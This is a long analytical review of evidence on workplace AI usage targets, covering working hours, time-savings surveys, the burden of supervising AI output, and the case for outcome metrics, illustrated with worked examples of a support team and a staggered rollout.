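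A count of pull requests also leaves out their size and quality. The new ones were larger, with a median of 61 lines instead of 35, and a higher share were new features and bug fixes, so developers don't seem to have split their work into pieces to reach the target. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI took over much of the reviewing. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift when an employer counts one task and not another. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes than before, so the shift has done no visible damage so far, though these data would not show problems that take years to appear.

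### Where the results agree and conflict

| Evidence | Comparison | Working time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivTrak, before and after adoption | Same people, no control group | More time in every category, spans not published | Not measured |
| Berkeley field study | One firm, observation and interviews | Longer, by employees' accounts | Higher, by the researchers' account |
| US time diaries | More and less exposed occupations | 3.75 hours a week more | Not measured, but higher wages |
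| Danish records | Users and non-users over time | No average change above 2% | Not measured |
| Korean survey | Users' own estimates | 3.8% less | Unrelated to time saved |
| Copilot trial | Random access | 1.3 hours a week less on email | Similar numbers of replies and documents |
| METR trials | Random access, task by task | 19% more per task, then 4% to 18% less | Not counted per day |
| Software company | Same developers, with a control group | One more active day a month | 1.46 times as many pull requests |

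The sharpest conflict is between the American diaries and the Danish records. The extra 3.75 hours a week in the diaries is about five times the largest average effect consistent with the Danish data. Both could be right if the added work is unpaid and done at home, since payroll records would miss hours that a diary would include. American employers may also find it easier to get extra hours from salaried staff. But the Danish researchers knew who used AI and could check that users' and non-users' hours had moved in parallel before ChatGPT, so their study is the better test of how AI affects the people who use it.

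The large differences in ActivTrak's data shrink or change direction in the Danish records and the Copilot trial, which both have a proper comparison. Neither study finds anything close to an extra 48 to 90 minutes of work a day. Neither measured the span of the workday, so it could still be longer, and a single prompt in the evening would be enough to extend it.

The studies disagree less about output than their range of results suggests. At the Berkeley researchers' firm and the software company, people worked somewhat more and got more done. In the Copilot trial and the Korean survey, people spent less time on the same work. This research offers little support for the prediction, made in the argument against usage targets, that employers will get longer days and nothing in return. The closest case is METR's first group of developers, who took longer to do the same tasks, though METR's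 later results suggest that better tools have since removed that problem for many of them.

However, none of these researchers randomly assigned a usage target. In most of the studies, people could decide when AI was worth using, and a target takes away part of that choice. The best evidence of the effect of a target still comes from the medical-device company that demanded 200 queries a month.

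## Surveys: what workers and companies say about the promised gains

Few of the longitudinal studies recorded what managers asked of workers once AI had sped up some of their tasks. Pollsters have since asked thousands of workers about this, as well as how much time AI saves and how satisfied they are with it. Most of the surveys' sponsors sell software or advice to employers, and the answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

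### How much time people say they save

Nearly half of American employees rarely or never use AI at work. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% used it at least a few times a year as of August, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, so these are probably the most reliable figures on use. Two other surveys found similar rates. In March, 55% of workers told the U.S. Census Bureau that they had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks on the job. In a summer survey by Northeastern University, 45% of workers used it at least monthly and another 10% had tried it once or twice.

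The surveys agree much less about how much time AI saves. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, reported the Northeastern results in November. The university surveyed 38,375 adults online, 20,275 of whom had jobs. Of those workers, 33% used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Only 9% said eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

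An average doesn't show how unevenly workers share the time savings. Suppose that out of 100 workers, 9 save ten hours a week each, 24 save three hours each and 67 save nothing. The average is 1.6 hours per worker, but two thirds save no time and nine workers account for 90 of the 162 hours saved.

Education makes a large difference to who saves time with AI, mostly because it affects who uses it. Among all workers, 59% of those with a graduate degree save at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of high school graduates. However, 74% of workers with a graduate degree use AI monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. Among users only, the shares saving at least an hour are about 80% and 67%. The share saving that much also varies by industry, from 74% of workers in information technology to 20% in hospitality. An employer who sets one AI usage target for the whole company is therefore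 likely to demand heavy use from some people whose work gains little from it.

Participants in Northeastern's survey came from an online panel, not a random sample. Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the US population, but people who enjoy technology are more likely to join such panels, and weighting can't fully correct for that.

Other surveys found larger savings. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs in October. The video-meeting company Zoom and the pollster Morning Consult surveyed more than 1,000 knowledge workers, and the consultancy BCG (2026) surveyed AI users around the world.

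| Survey | Who answered | Smaller savings per week | Larger savings per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Used AI at work in the past week | 61% save an hour or more | 15% save over four hours |
| Northeastern | Use AI at work at least monthly | 73% save an hour or more | 20% save eight hours or more |
| Hubstaff | AI users who reported savings | 76% save an hour or more | 32% save four hours or more |
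| Zoom | Knowledge workers who use AI | 76% save 2.5 hours or more | 43% save five hours or more |
| BCG | Regular users in white-collar jobs who manage nobody | – | 42% save a full workday or more |

The table gives Northeastern's figures as shares of AI users instead of all workers, and converts Zoom's daily figures to a five-day week.

The estimates differ partly because the surveys counted different people. Hubstaff's percentages leave out AI users who saved no time, which raises them, and BCG counted only regular users. The wording of the questions probably matters too. Zoom's figures are for savings per day, and someone thinking of a good day may say "half an hour" without considering how often such days occur. The Census Bureau, which has no AI product to sell, asked people how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without AI, which requires a more careful estimate.

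Senior staff report the largest savings. In BCG's slides, 60% of leaders reported saving at least a workday per week, compared with 52% of managers and 42% of non-managerial employees. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reported a similar divide in December: most ordinary workers disagreed with their bosses that the day had got shorter. "The higher you go in a company, the more they believe in AI," an executive at the software company WalkMe told Channel Dive, as quoted in CIO Dive. A manager who saves a day a week may assume that everyone on the team does too, and set workloads or usage targets to match.

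### Supervising AI output

In June, Hale (2026), in *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*, reported on TechRadar that people were losing productivity to checking AI's work. The term comes from Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, who surveyed 6,000 full-time computer-based workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia between December 2025 and January 2026. By "botsitting" they mean everything people do to make AI usable. Respondents spent 6.4 hours a week on it:

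| Activity | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 |
| Checking its output | 2.2 |
| Working out and fixing what went wrong | 1.7 |
| Other work, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |

The same people said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week. Subtracting the 6.4 hours of supervision would leave a net saving of 4.6 hours, but only if respondents hadn't already subtracted that time in their answers. Paul Leonardi, a co-author, suggests they hadn't. In the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, he said that most people don't realise how long they spend working on the tools to get the savings they report.

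The 11 hours may also describe how much work AI does rather than how much time it frees. Respondents estimated that AI automated 27% of their work output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. Hinds and colleagues may have converted that percentage into hours, though this is a guess.

The share of saved time that goes to supervising AI depends on what counts as supervision. All 6.4 hours amount to 58% of the 11 hours saved, while fixing, cleaning up and switching tools take 1.9 hours, or 17%. HRD's *AI productivity gains offset by rework costs, study finds* reports Workday's figure for time lost to rework as 37%, which falls between the two. Some supervision is also worth the time. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for low achievers.

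The reported hours are hard to reconcile with activity logs. Botsitting took 37% of the time people spent on AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week, or three and a half hours a day. ActivTrak's October analysis counted as little as 45 minutes a day as heavy use. Logs miss some of the checking, but respondents said they spent 36% of their AI time, or about 75 minutes a day, just using the tools to produce work. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards technology firms and heavy adopters. Even so, respondents probably overestimated their hours, which are better read as a sign that supervising AI feels like a large part of the job.

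A survey of 1,106 employed US adults by the research group Epoch AI suggests a lighter burden. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid only 5%. But Hinds and colleagues found that 36% of AI sessions failed and needed a restart or substantial rework. Both could be right if people count outputs differently from sessions. Someone who gives up on two chats and then uses the draft from a third almost unchanged could count two failed sessions but only one output, which was good. Light editing can also mean that workers didn't check the output carefully, since 41% of workers in the Work AI Index sometimes delivered AI-made work they couldn't explain.

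Some of the supervision falls on people who didn't use the AI. In Hubstaff's poll, 53% of AI users received work from colleagues at least once a month that needed substantial correction, and 45% spent an hour or more a week reviewing or fixing such work. Hinds and colleagues found less in their survey, where 30% of workers corrected or redid AI-assisted work at least weekly, and each incident took roughly 20 minutes. Hubstaff included ordinary reviewing, which may explain the difference.

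The AI company Glean sponsors the Work AI Institute, which published the index. Glean sells software that helps AI find information inside a company. In the index, the largest part of botsitting is supplying that information by hand, and one of the main remedies is to give AI better context, so the results suit Glean well. The academic co-authors give the work some independence from Glean, but one of them, Aruna Ranganathan, also co-wrote the Berkeley field study, so the index and that study aren't fully separate sources.

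### Whether employers expect more

In Hubstaff's poll, 46% of AI users reported higher workload expectations after they started using AI, and only 5% reported lower ones. This doesn't show that AI caused the increase, since expectations could have gone up because of layoffs or a new manager. The published results also include no comparable figure for non-users. If 40% of non-users had also reported a rise, AI would explain little of the 46%.

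In a survey by WalkMe, which sells software that guides staff through other software, more than half of respondents said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same amount of time, CIO Dive reported in August. Fortune (2026) reported a sample of 2,037 working US adults. The question named AI as the cause, so answering it accurately requires workers to know why their managers want more, and the wording suggests an explanation to those who hadn't thought of one.

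Lazer and colleagues had a better comparison, between workplaces where almost everyone used AI and workplaces where only a few people did. The share of workers who said their employer had expected more of them since AI became available was 66% in the first group and 25% in the second. The 25% roughly shows how often workers report rising expectations even when few people at their workplace use AI. The difference of 41 percentage points could be an effect of AI, but it could also be selection again, because demanding employers may adopt AI sooner.

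Few surveys asked whether employers require AI use. One by ResumeTemplates, a job-application site, covered 1,250 full-time US corporate workers in February. According to In Business Phoenix's *Artificial Intelligence, Workload, and Productivity Expectations*, 21% said their employer required them to use AI and another 39% said their employer expected it. A requirement to use AI at all is much weaker than a quota of 200 queries a month, so usage targets are probably rarer than 21%. The Journal of Accountancy reported that 59% of respondents in the same survey said AI had increased the pressure to perform at a higher level. Without a breakdown by whether AI use was compulsory, it is unclear whether people required to use it feel more of that pressure.

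### Saved time and a heavier load

The same person can say, without contradiction, that AI saves her time and that she has more to do. Suppose Ana at the furniture shop used to answer 40 emails a day at 10 minutes each. With AI, each takes 8 minutes, including checking the draft. Her manager notices and raises the daily number to 52. Ana also spends 20 minutes a day correcting a colleague's AI-written notes.

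Time saved = 52 × (10 − 8) = 104 minutes

Change in her day = (52 × 8 + 20) − (40 × 10) = 436 − 400 = +36 minutes

Ana can truthfully tell a pollster that AI saves her well over an hour a day, that her manager expects more, and that she works 36 minutes longer. Even without the colleague's notes, her day would be 16 minutes longer, because she has 30% more emails and spends only 20% less time on each.

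The example also shows a weakness in the Census Bureau's question. Without AI, Ana would have needed 80 more minutes to finish 40 emails and 104 more to finish 52. Her reported saving goes up because her manager gave her more work, even though the tool is no faster. A company that adds enough work can therefore increase both reported savings and the length of the workday.

The work can also become more tiring without taking longer. If the assistant handles the simple emails, Ana gets less rest between the difficult complaints. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported in November that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in mental effort. In BCG's survey, 41% of regular users reported a higher cognitive load, meaning that the work demanded more concentration, while two thirds reported higher job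 satisfaction. At least 8% must therefore have reported both, and possibly many more did.

### Who keeps the saved time

Zoom's survey is the main evidence that workers keep some of the time for themselves. *Workers are using AI to sneak out for spin classes* (Royle, 2026), published in Fortune in March, reported that most people were using AI to leave their desks instead of taking on more tasks. Fortune published nearly the same article again on 6 December as *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle, 2026), so the findings date from at least March.

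The survey answers don't fully support Royle's conclusion. Zoom found that 80% of AI users "would" use the time gained for a genuine break, but that is only what they intend to do. It also found that 70% said AI was helping them step away from the screen, but that could mean anything from an hour at the gym every day to a proper lunch once a month. Zoom also sells AI tools that write up meetings, and the claim that "AI gives you your lunch break back" helps advertise them.

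Hubstaff's poll supports Royle's point more directly, because it covered what people did with the time they saved. The most common answer, at 39%, was finishing work earlier, while 26% put the time into additional tasks and 15% said little had changed. This casts some doubt on the claim that AI lengthens workdays. Hubstaff's chief executive complained that most organisations aren't "capturing" the time as capacity, but Hubstaff is a time-tracking company and can offer to sell them help with that.

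If Hubstaff's percentages all refer to AI users, at least 20% of them reported higher expectations but did not say they put saved time into extra tasks (46% minus 26%). Some may have ignored the expectations, while others may have had no saved time and worked longer or faster to meet them. These respondents are the most at risk of overwork, and Hubstaff could identify them by comparing each person's answers to the two questions.

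Breaks like those in Zoom's survey could help explain the longer workday spans ActivTrak found, if people make up for a midday gym class by working later.

In the Work AI Index, 32% of workers hid their AI use. Hinds and colleagues think many do so because people who finish early get more work. Employers disagree about who should benefit from the time AI saves. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that the smartest companies would cut an hour from the workday without cutting pay. Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, told Fortune that shorter weeks were not coming soon, because companies under cost pressure have to get more out of people.

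### What workers are dissatisfied with

Headlines about unhappy workers often combine complaints that call for different responses. In November, *AI promised big productivity benefits, but workers aren't happy* (Hale, 2026) described disappointment with the results so far. A worker could be disappointed because the chatbot makes mistakes, because it works well and her manager doubled her quota, or because the company kept all the time the chatbot saved.

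Frustration with the tools is common but often mild. Canadian HR Reporter's *How's your 'AI at work' plan going?* cites a Korn Ferry survey in which nine out of ten AI users had gone back to doing something without AI "at least once" out of frustration, which is a low bar. The same article cites a WalkMe survey in which 88% of executives thought staff had adequate AI tools, while only 21% of workers agreed. But 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup in May that it had a positive effect on their productivity. Better tools or training, or permission not to use AI for tasks it does badly, would address the frustration. A usage target makes the frustration worse by keeping people on a tool that doesn't help them.

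Complaints about expectations can be strongest where the tools work, because a manager who sees savings has a reason to ask for more. A limit on new tasks might help these workers, but better software wouldn't. The pace of change adds to the strain. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* reports that, of 2,900 full-time UK workers surveyed, 58% were optimistic about AI at work and 61% felt overwhelmed by how fast it was developing. At least 19% must have felt both, so workers can feel overwhelmed without opposing AI.

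A dispute over saved time resembles a dispute over pay. Someone who gets 20% more done in the same hours may like the tool and the work but still object that her salary and finishing time haven't changed. The surveys are least informative about this complaint, since most asked what people did with the saved time, not whether they thought it was divided fairly. Northeastern's results do suggest that the gains are already unequal. When Lazer and colleagues valued each saved hour by household income, the 10% of workers with the most valuable savings accounted for 68% of the total value.

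Pressure to use AI can also distort survey answers. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported in November that employees lie about how much AI has helped them and feel pressure to use it even when it slows them down. In WalkMe's August survey, 28.3% admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% a year earlier. A third of workers in the Work AI Index exaggerated their AI skills, while another third played down how much AI helped them, so the errors run in both directions. Honest answers can be wrong too. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. An employer with a usage target should be especially wary of its own staff surveys, because employees who fear for their ratings have little reason to say that AI doesn't help.

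### Why the gains rarely appear in company results

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The furniture shop pays Ana the same salary whether or not the AI assistant saves her an hour, and it also has to pay for the assistant. Its profit rises only if it sells more, pays for fewer hours or avoids hiring somebody. If Ana uses the hour to go home early or write kinder replies, she or the customers may benefit, but the accounts show only the extra cost.

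AI use has been rising while the share of companies with a visible effect on profit has stayed at 37%, which weakens the case for treating usage as a stand-in for results. Workers could still be right about their savings, and the gains could still be growing, because a company whose profit rose by 1% from AI last year and 5% this year counts the same in both surveys.

Question wording also makes the gap between workers and companies look larger than it is. In the Work AI Index, 75% of workers said AI made them more productive, but only 13% said their organisation was performing significantly better because of it. "More productive" is much easier to agree with than "significantly better". Gallup's May figures have a similar gap, with 65% seeing a positive effect on their own productivity and 14% strongly agreeing that AI had transformed how work gets done in their organisation. The gap shrinks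 to three percentage points if we count only the 17% who called the effect on their productivity "extremely positive".

Many of these respondents also had little to base their judgement on. In the Work AI Index, only 42% said their organisation measured productivity or output gains from AI.

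## Outcome measures: what employers are advised to track instead

In a survey of ActivTrak's customers, who already pay for software that measures work, half of the leaders said they did not yet measure AI's impact (Altemus, 2026, *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption*). Many employers count AI use instead. Garner (2026) wrote in *Token maxxing is your AI program’s quiet failure mode* that they settle on such numbers because they are easy to track and look good in reports. Much of the plentiful advice on better measures comes from people who sell software, and hardly anyone has tested it.

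### Who recommends what

Mauch asked leaders to look for measurable gains and distinguished between using AI and integrating it into routine work. Sugue concluded from ActivTrak's figures that how an employer deploys AI may matter as much as how many people use it, because AI built into existing software seems less likely to break people's concentration than a chatbot in a browser tab. This is plausible but untested, since ActivTrak compared people in different jobs and the Copilot trial compared a built-in assistant with no assistant. An employer could test it fairly easily by randomly assigning half of a team to built-in AI and the rest to a browser chatbot.

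Farris, ActivTrak's chief executive, recommended moderate AI use for most roles, meaning Stage 2 of the company's maturity scale. At that stage, a sales representative might produce a quote from five systems with one prompt and then check it. Farris also advised leaders to map how work flows before they bring in AI, to make small fixes instead of one big change, and to match the AI model to the task. ActivTrak learnt the last point when its spending on Anthropic's models rose because employees routinely used the newest and most powerful one to rewrite customer emails.

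The case for Stage 2 rests on "healthy utilisation", which peaked there at 75% and was about five percentage points lower at Stage 3. ActivTrak's *Insights Data Glossary* defines "healthy" as productive hours within 20% of a goal, which is 7 hours a day by default, so the healthy range is 5.6 to 8.4 hours. Someone who uses AI to finish seven hours of work in five would be classed as "underutilised". People at Stage 3 had shorter workdays than people at Stage 2, so part of the five-point drop may come from employees who finished their work sooner. Neither Farris nor Altemus reports how many people were above the healthy range and how many were below it. Stage 2 is also a level of AI use, so an employer who followed the advice to move people there would again be setting a usage target.

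TechRadar published at least three opinion pieces on the subject, including Garner's. Finlayson (2026) makes the general case in *AI success depends on business outcomes, not usage vanity metrics*, published two days before ActivTrak's release. In *Stop measuring AI usage. Start building AI capability*, Jayaraman wants employers to look at how well people can instruct an AI, judge its output and notice when it has made something up. Jayaraman is chief AI officer at Cornerstone, which sells staff training software. The piece cites a survey of 2,000 American and British workers in which nearly half had received no formal AI training and 17% admitted pretending to use AI. Jayaraman proposes making the heads of technology and human resources jointly answerable for whether AI use produces results.

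An employer could measure skill with AI by giving staff AI drafts with planted mistakes and counting how many mistakes they catch. This would be more informative than counting prompts, but it wouldn't measure outcomes. Someone who is excellent at checking AI drafts may have a job where drafting takes ten minutes a week, so the skill would have little effect on their overall work.

Scott Wu, who runs the AI coding company Cognition, said companies should measure employees on output, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*. Wu thinks they should still measure AI usage too. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) recommends that software teams track quality alongside activity, using measures such as the share of changes that cause a failure, the time colleagues spend reviewing, and the amount of rework.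 In LeadDev's survey, only 19% of respondents rated tokenmaxxing effective, and 57% said it failed to gauge real value.

The Berkeley researchers, who found that AI intensified work, proposed limits on how people work with AI, not a new metric. In the interview with Counts, Ye described an "AI practice" of planned pauses, sequencing and time with colleagues. Before a major decision, a team might stop briefly to raise a counterargument or say which of the organisation's goals the decision serves. It would also batch non-urgent updates instead of reacting to each AI output as it appears, and protect time for uninterrupted work and conversation. The proposal is a reasonable response to what the researchers saw, but Ye reported no trial of it. A company could test it by having half its teams adopt the practice and comparing their evening work and error rates with those of the other teams.

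Two studies come closest to testing this advice. Gong and colleagues' study supports a lower usage target but doesn't identify the best replacement for it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, management set a target for output, much as Wu suggests, but the announcement alone seems to have had little effect.

### A support team before and after AI

Whether AI appears to have worked can depend on which outcome metric an employer chooses. Suppose a support team of ten people closes 400 cases a week in 400 hours, and customers reopen 5% of them because the problem has come back. A few months after the company gives them an AI assistant, the team closes 460 cases a week in 440 hours, and customers reopen 9%.

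A good measure here is the number of lasting solutions per hour:

Lasting solutions per hour = cases closed × (1 − share reopened) ÷ hours worked

Before: 400 × 0.95 ÷ 400 = 0.950

After: 460 × 0.91 ÷ 440 = 0.951

| What the dashboard shows | Before | After | What a manager might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who use the assistant daily (invented) | 0% | 90% | The rollout succeeded |
| Cases closed | 400 | 460 | Output is up 15% |
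| Cases closed per hour | 1.000 | 1.045 | Staff are 4.5% faster |
| Hours saved, at the old speed | – | 20 | AI frees up half a job |
| Hours worked | 400 | 440 | Staff are working 10% longer |
| Cases reopened | 20 | 41 | Quality has got worse |
| Lasting solutions | 380 | 419 | Customers get 10% more help |
| Lasting solutions per hour | 0.950 | 0.951 | Nothing has changed |

All of these figures are correct. The "hours saved" are the difference between the 460 hours that 460 cases would once have taken and the 440 they take now. The staff could truthfully report that saving while twice as many customers had to come back with the same problem. Dave Coplin, an author and speaker on technology at work, argued in a conference talk that businesses should judge AI by customer value and not by hours saved, according to TechTarget's *AI ROI*.

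With the assistant, the company has gained 39 lasting solutions a week for 40 more hours of work. At the old rate, an additional full-time employee would have produced 38. The gain is about the same as from that hire, but the existing ten people worked the extra hours and the company also has to pay for the AI.

The result also depends on which hours the company counts. If the 40 extra hours are unpaid, lasting solutions per *paid* hour rise from 0.950 to 1.047, a 10% gain that comes entirely from the overtime. An employer who counts only paid hours for salaried staff could easily mistake overwork for productivity.

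Each person's day has gone from 8 hours to 8.8. If ActivTrak's software logs all of that as productive time, utilisation against the default 7-hour goal rises from 114% to 126%, and the team moves from "healthy" to "overutilised". The manager would see that the days had become too long, but not that the team was solving more problems per week and no more per hour.

### How a staggered rollout isolates AI's effect

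The assistant may be useful even though the figure stayed flat at 0.951. The company may have launched a complicated product in the same months, which could have made the cases harder. To find out, it could give the assistant to one team now and to a similar team three months later. Until then, the second team's results would show what would probably have happened without AI.

| Lasting solutions per hour | Before | After | Change |
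|---|---|---|---|
| Team with the assistant | 0.950 | 0.951 | +0.001 |
| Team still waiting for it | 0.950 | 0.900 | −0.050 |

Estimated effect of AI = 0.001 − (−0.050) = +0.051

Without the assistant, the first team would probably have fallen to 0.900 as well, so AI has raised its results by about 6%. If the waiting team had instead improved to 0.990, perhaps because of a better manual, the estimate would be −0.039 and the assistant would be harming results. The company should make the same calculation for hours. If the waiting team's week also grew by 30 hours, AI accounts for only 10 of the first team's 40 extra hours.

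The company can check the result when the second team gets the assistant. If AI caused the first team's gain, the second team should improve by a similar amount relative to the first. If it doesn't, the gain may have come from something particular to the first team, such as a new supervisor.

The company should choose by lottery which team gets the AI assistant first, because managers tend to volunteer their most enthusiastic people. It should also assign cases to the teams at random. If both teams draw from one queue and the team with AI takes the easy cases, the other team gets the hard ones and the assistant seems more effective than it is.

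Two teams may be too few for a quick answer. If chance moves each team's weekly result by about 5%, the company needs roughly 16 weeks of data before the rollout and 16 after it to reduce the margin of error to 5%. Even then, a 6% effect would be barely distinguishable from chance. Ten teams would give an answer sooner, and one resignation would affect the result less.

This design tests the effect of the assistant. To test the effect of a usage target, the company would need to let some teams use the assistant as they like and require others to use it, say, twenty times a day. If the teams with the target worked longer and solved no more cases, that would be direct evidence against usage targets.

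### The 7% to 10% range

In March, ActivTrak reported that employees who spent 7% to 10% of their work hours in AI tools had the highest productivity of any usage tier, at 95%, though only 3% of AI users were in that range. Williams (2026) repeated the figure in *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads*, and Altemus called the range a "sweet spot" and the people in it the most productive AI users. The figure looks like a way for employers to avoid the work of measuring outcomes.

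The release doesn't define the 95%. The figure most likely means productive time as a share of total time, which the company's glossary calls "productivity efficiency". Since ActivTrak counts productive time by application, the 95% would measure where people spent their time, not what they achieved.

The figure also depends on how the account classifies the AI tool itself. Suppose someone is at her screen for 480 minutes, of which she spends 40 (8.3%) in a chatbot and 30 on personal websites. If her company classifies the chatbot as productive, her score is:

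(480 − 30) ÷ 480 = 93.8%

If the company classifies it as unproductive, the score is:

(480 − 30 − 40) ÷ 480 = 85.4%

She did the same work in both cases. For anyone in the 7% to 10% range, how the AI tool is classified can change the score by 7 to 10 percentage points. That may be larger than the differences between the tiers, though the release doesn't include the other tiers' scores. If the next tier down is at 94%, the sweet spot's score is barely higher.

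The 95% could instead mean productive hours as a share of the daily goal. With the default 7-hour goal, the most productive tier would then have 6 hours 39 minutes of productive time a day, only three minutes more than the average for all employees in the same report (6 hours 36 minutes).

Selection is a problem here too. If 80% of the 163,638 employees used AI and 3% of those were in the range, that is about 3,900 people, or three to four per company. They may well have jobs with a lot of screen work and few reasons to open a personal website. Altemus wrote that high performers were using AI to increase output, but ActivTrak's data don't include output.

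An employer could still quickly turn the range into a usage target. ActivTrak already sells reports on who uses AI and how often, and its *AI Insights That Show the Real Impact on Work* also advertises benchmarks and goal-tracking. In an eight-hour day, 7% to 10% is 34 to 48 minutes. According to Altemus, 57% of AI users spend less than 1% of their hours in AI tools, so they would have to add about half an hour a day to reach the range. Some could use that time well, but others could leave a chatbot open for a few minutes at a time while they read something on paper, since passive time counts too.

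The top of the range also overlaps with ActivTrak's definition of a heavy user, which starts at 45 minutes a day. Someone who spends 47 minutes in AI tools over five sessions would be in both the most productive tier of the March report and the group with interrupted focus sessions in the October report.

### Objections to outcome metrics

Employees can game outcome measures as well as usage measures. If the support team's manager rewards lasting solutions, staff can split one problem into two cases, or log a returning customer as a new case so that the old one never counts as reopened. They can also avoid difficult customers. Holmström and Milgrom's model applies to outcomes as it does to AI use, because a reward for closing cases takes effort away from anything the case system doesn't count, such as helping a new colleague.

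Still, a lasting solution is harder to fake than AI use. Ana at the furniture shop can raise her usage count by having the AI reword a finished email, but a customer with a broken chair will write in again even if Ana marks the case as solved. The company can count any further contact from the same customer within two weeks and read a random sample of closed cases. It can also use the figures to judge the AI assistant rather than the staff, who have much less reason to distort results that don't affect their pay.

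An employer that tracks only costs can also mislead itself. Dev Interrupted's *Whether tokenmaxxing or tokenminimizing, you’re measuring the wrong thing* reports that, within weeks of closing its token ranking, Meta told staff it would cap token use. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told them that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". This applies to low usage as well as high. A cap reduces the AI bill, but if the support team's reopened cases double because staff can no longer have the assistant check their replies, the company loses more than it saves. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, recommends linking cost, performance and risk, which would show both the savings and the losses.

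A more serious difficulty is that much office work has no clear unit of output. A policy adviser may write four briefings a year, and the best may be one that persuades a minister not to act. Because productivity is hard to define, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Personal Productivity*, had 24 knowledge workers keep diaries for two weeks and then interviewed them. They noted that tracking tools often measure productivity simply as time spent in work-related applications, as ActivTrak does.

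An employer can partly measure AI's effect by tracking a recurring piece of the job. A legal department could measure the days from a request to a signed contract, and a policy team could have senior colleagues rate briefings without knowing which ones involved AI. But no employer will detect a 10% improvement from four briefings a year, and for some jobs nobody can measure AI's effect. The manager then has to rely on judgement, and a count of prompts would provide no information about the briefings.

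EM360Tech points out that a manager can pull usage figures from a dashboard at once, but value takes longer to appear because it often depends on changes around the technology. The support team must wait two weeks to learn whether a solution lasted. A sales team with annual contracts may wait a year to see whether customers renew, and by then the company will probably be using a different AI model.

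Usage metrics are useful for working out why a result is flat. If the number of lasting solutions hasn't changed and nobody has opened the assistant, the company has learnt nothing about the assistant. If everybody uses it all day, low usage isn't the problem. Some employers also want to push people to start using AI. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) describes supporters of token rankings who see them as a necessary push because many developers remain sceptical of AI's output. An employer that does push can use the outcome figures to decide when to stop.

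### Monitoring and disclosure

Closer measurement can also mean closer surveillance. In September, Cawley (2026) reported in *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI* that nearly all workers wanted employers to be legally required to disclose AI monitoring. In November, Hale (2026) reported in *Now is the time for employers to be open* that employees say more bosses are using tracking software, and that they want its use declared publicly. Hale added that such software is not very effective.

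Respondents give up nothing by supporting disclosure, so the finding that "almost all" do is less surprising than it sounds. Disclosure is also a narrower demand than an end to monitoring. An employee may accept that her employer counts closed cases and still want to know whether it reads her prompts.

Outcome metrics can be less intrusive than usage metrics. The calculation for the support team needs three weekly totals: cases closed, cases reopened and hours worked. The first two are already in the case system, and the company doesn't need to know which applications anyone opened, or when. An employer that wants to rank people by AI usage needs a record of each person's behaviour.

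The protection disappears if a manager breaks the totals down by person and by hour, as the supervisor in Anthropic's interviews did with a team of twelve. It is also weak in very small teams, where everybody can guess whose cases came back. An employer could set a minimum group size and keep the figures out of individual reviews.

Employees who know what a company counts can aim for it. Keeping the measure secret doesn't prevent this for long, since staff tend to guess what it is, and they may guess wrong. Reassuring them may not help either, as Amazon found with its token figures. A company that wants staff to ignore a usage count would have to show them which figures it does use in reviews and let them check.
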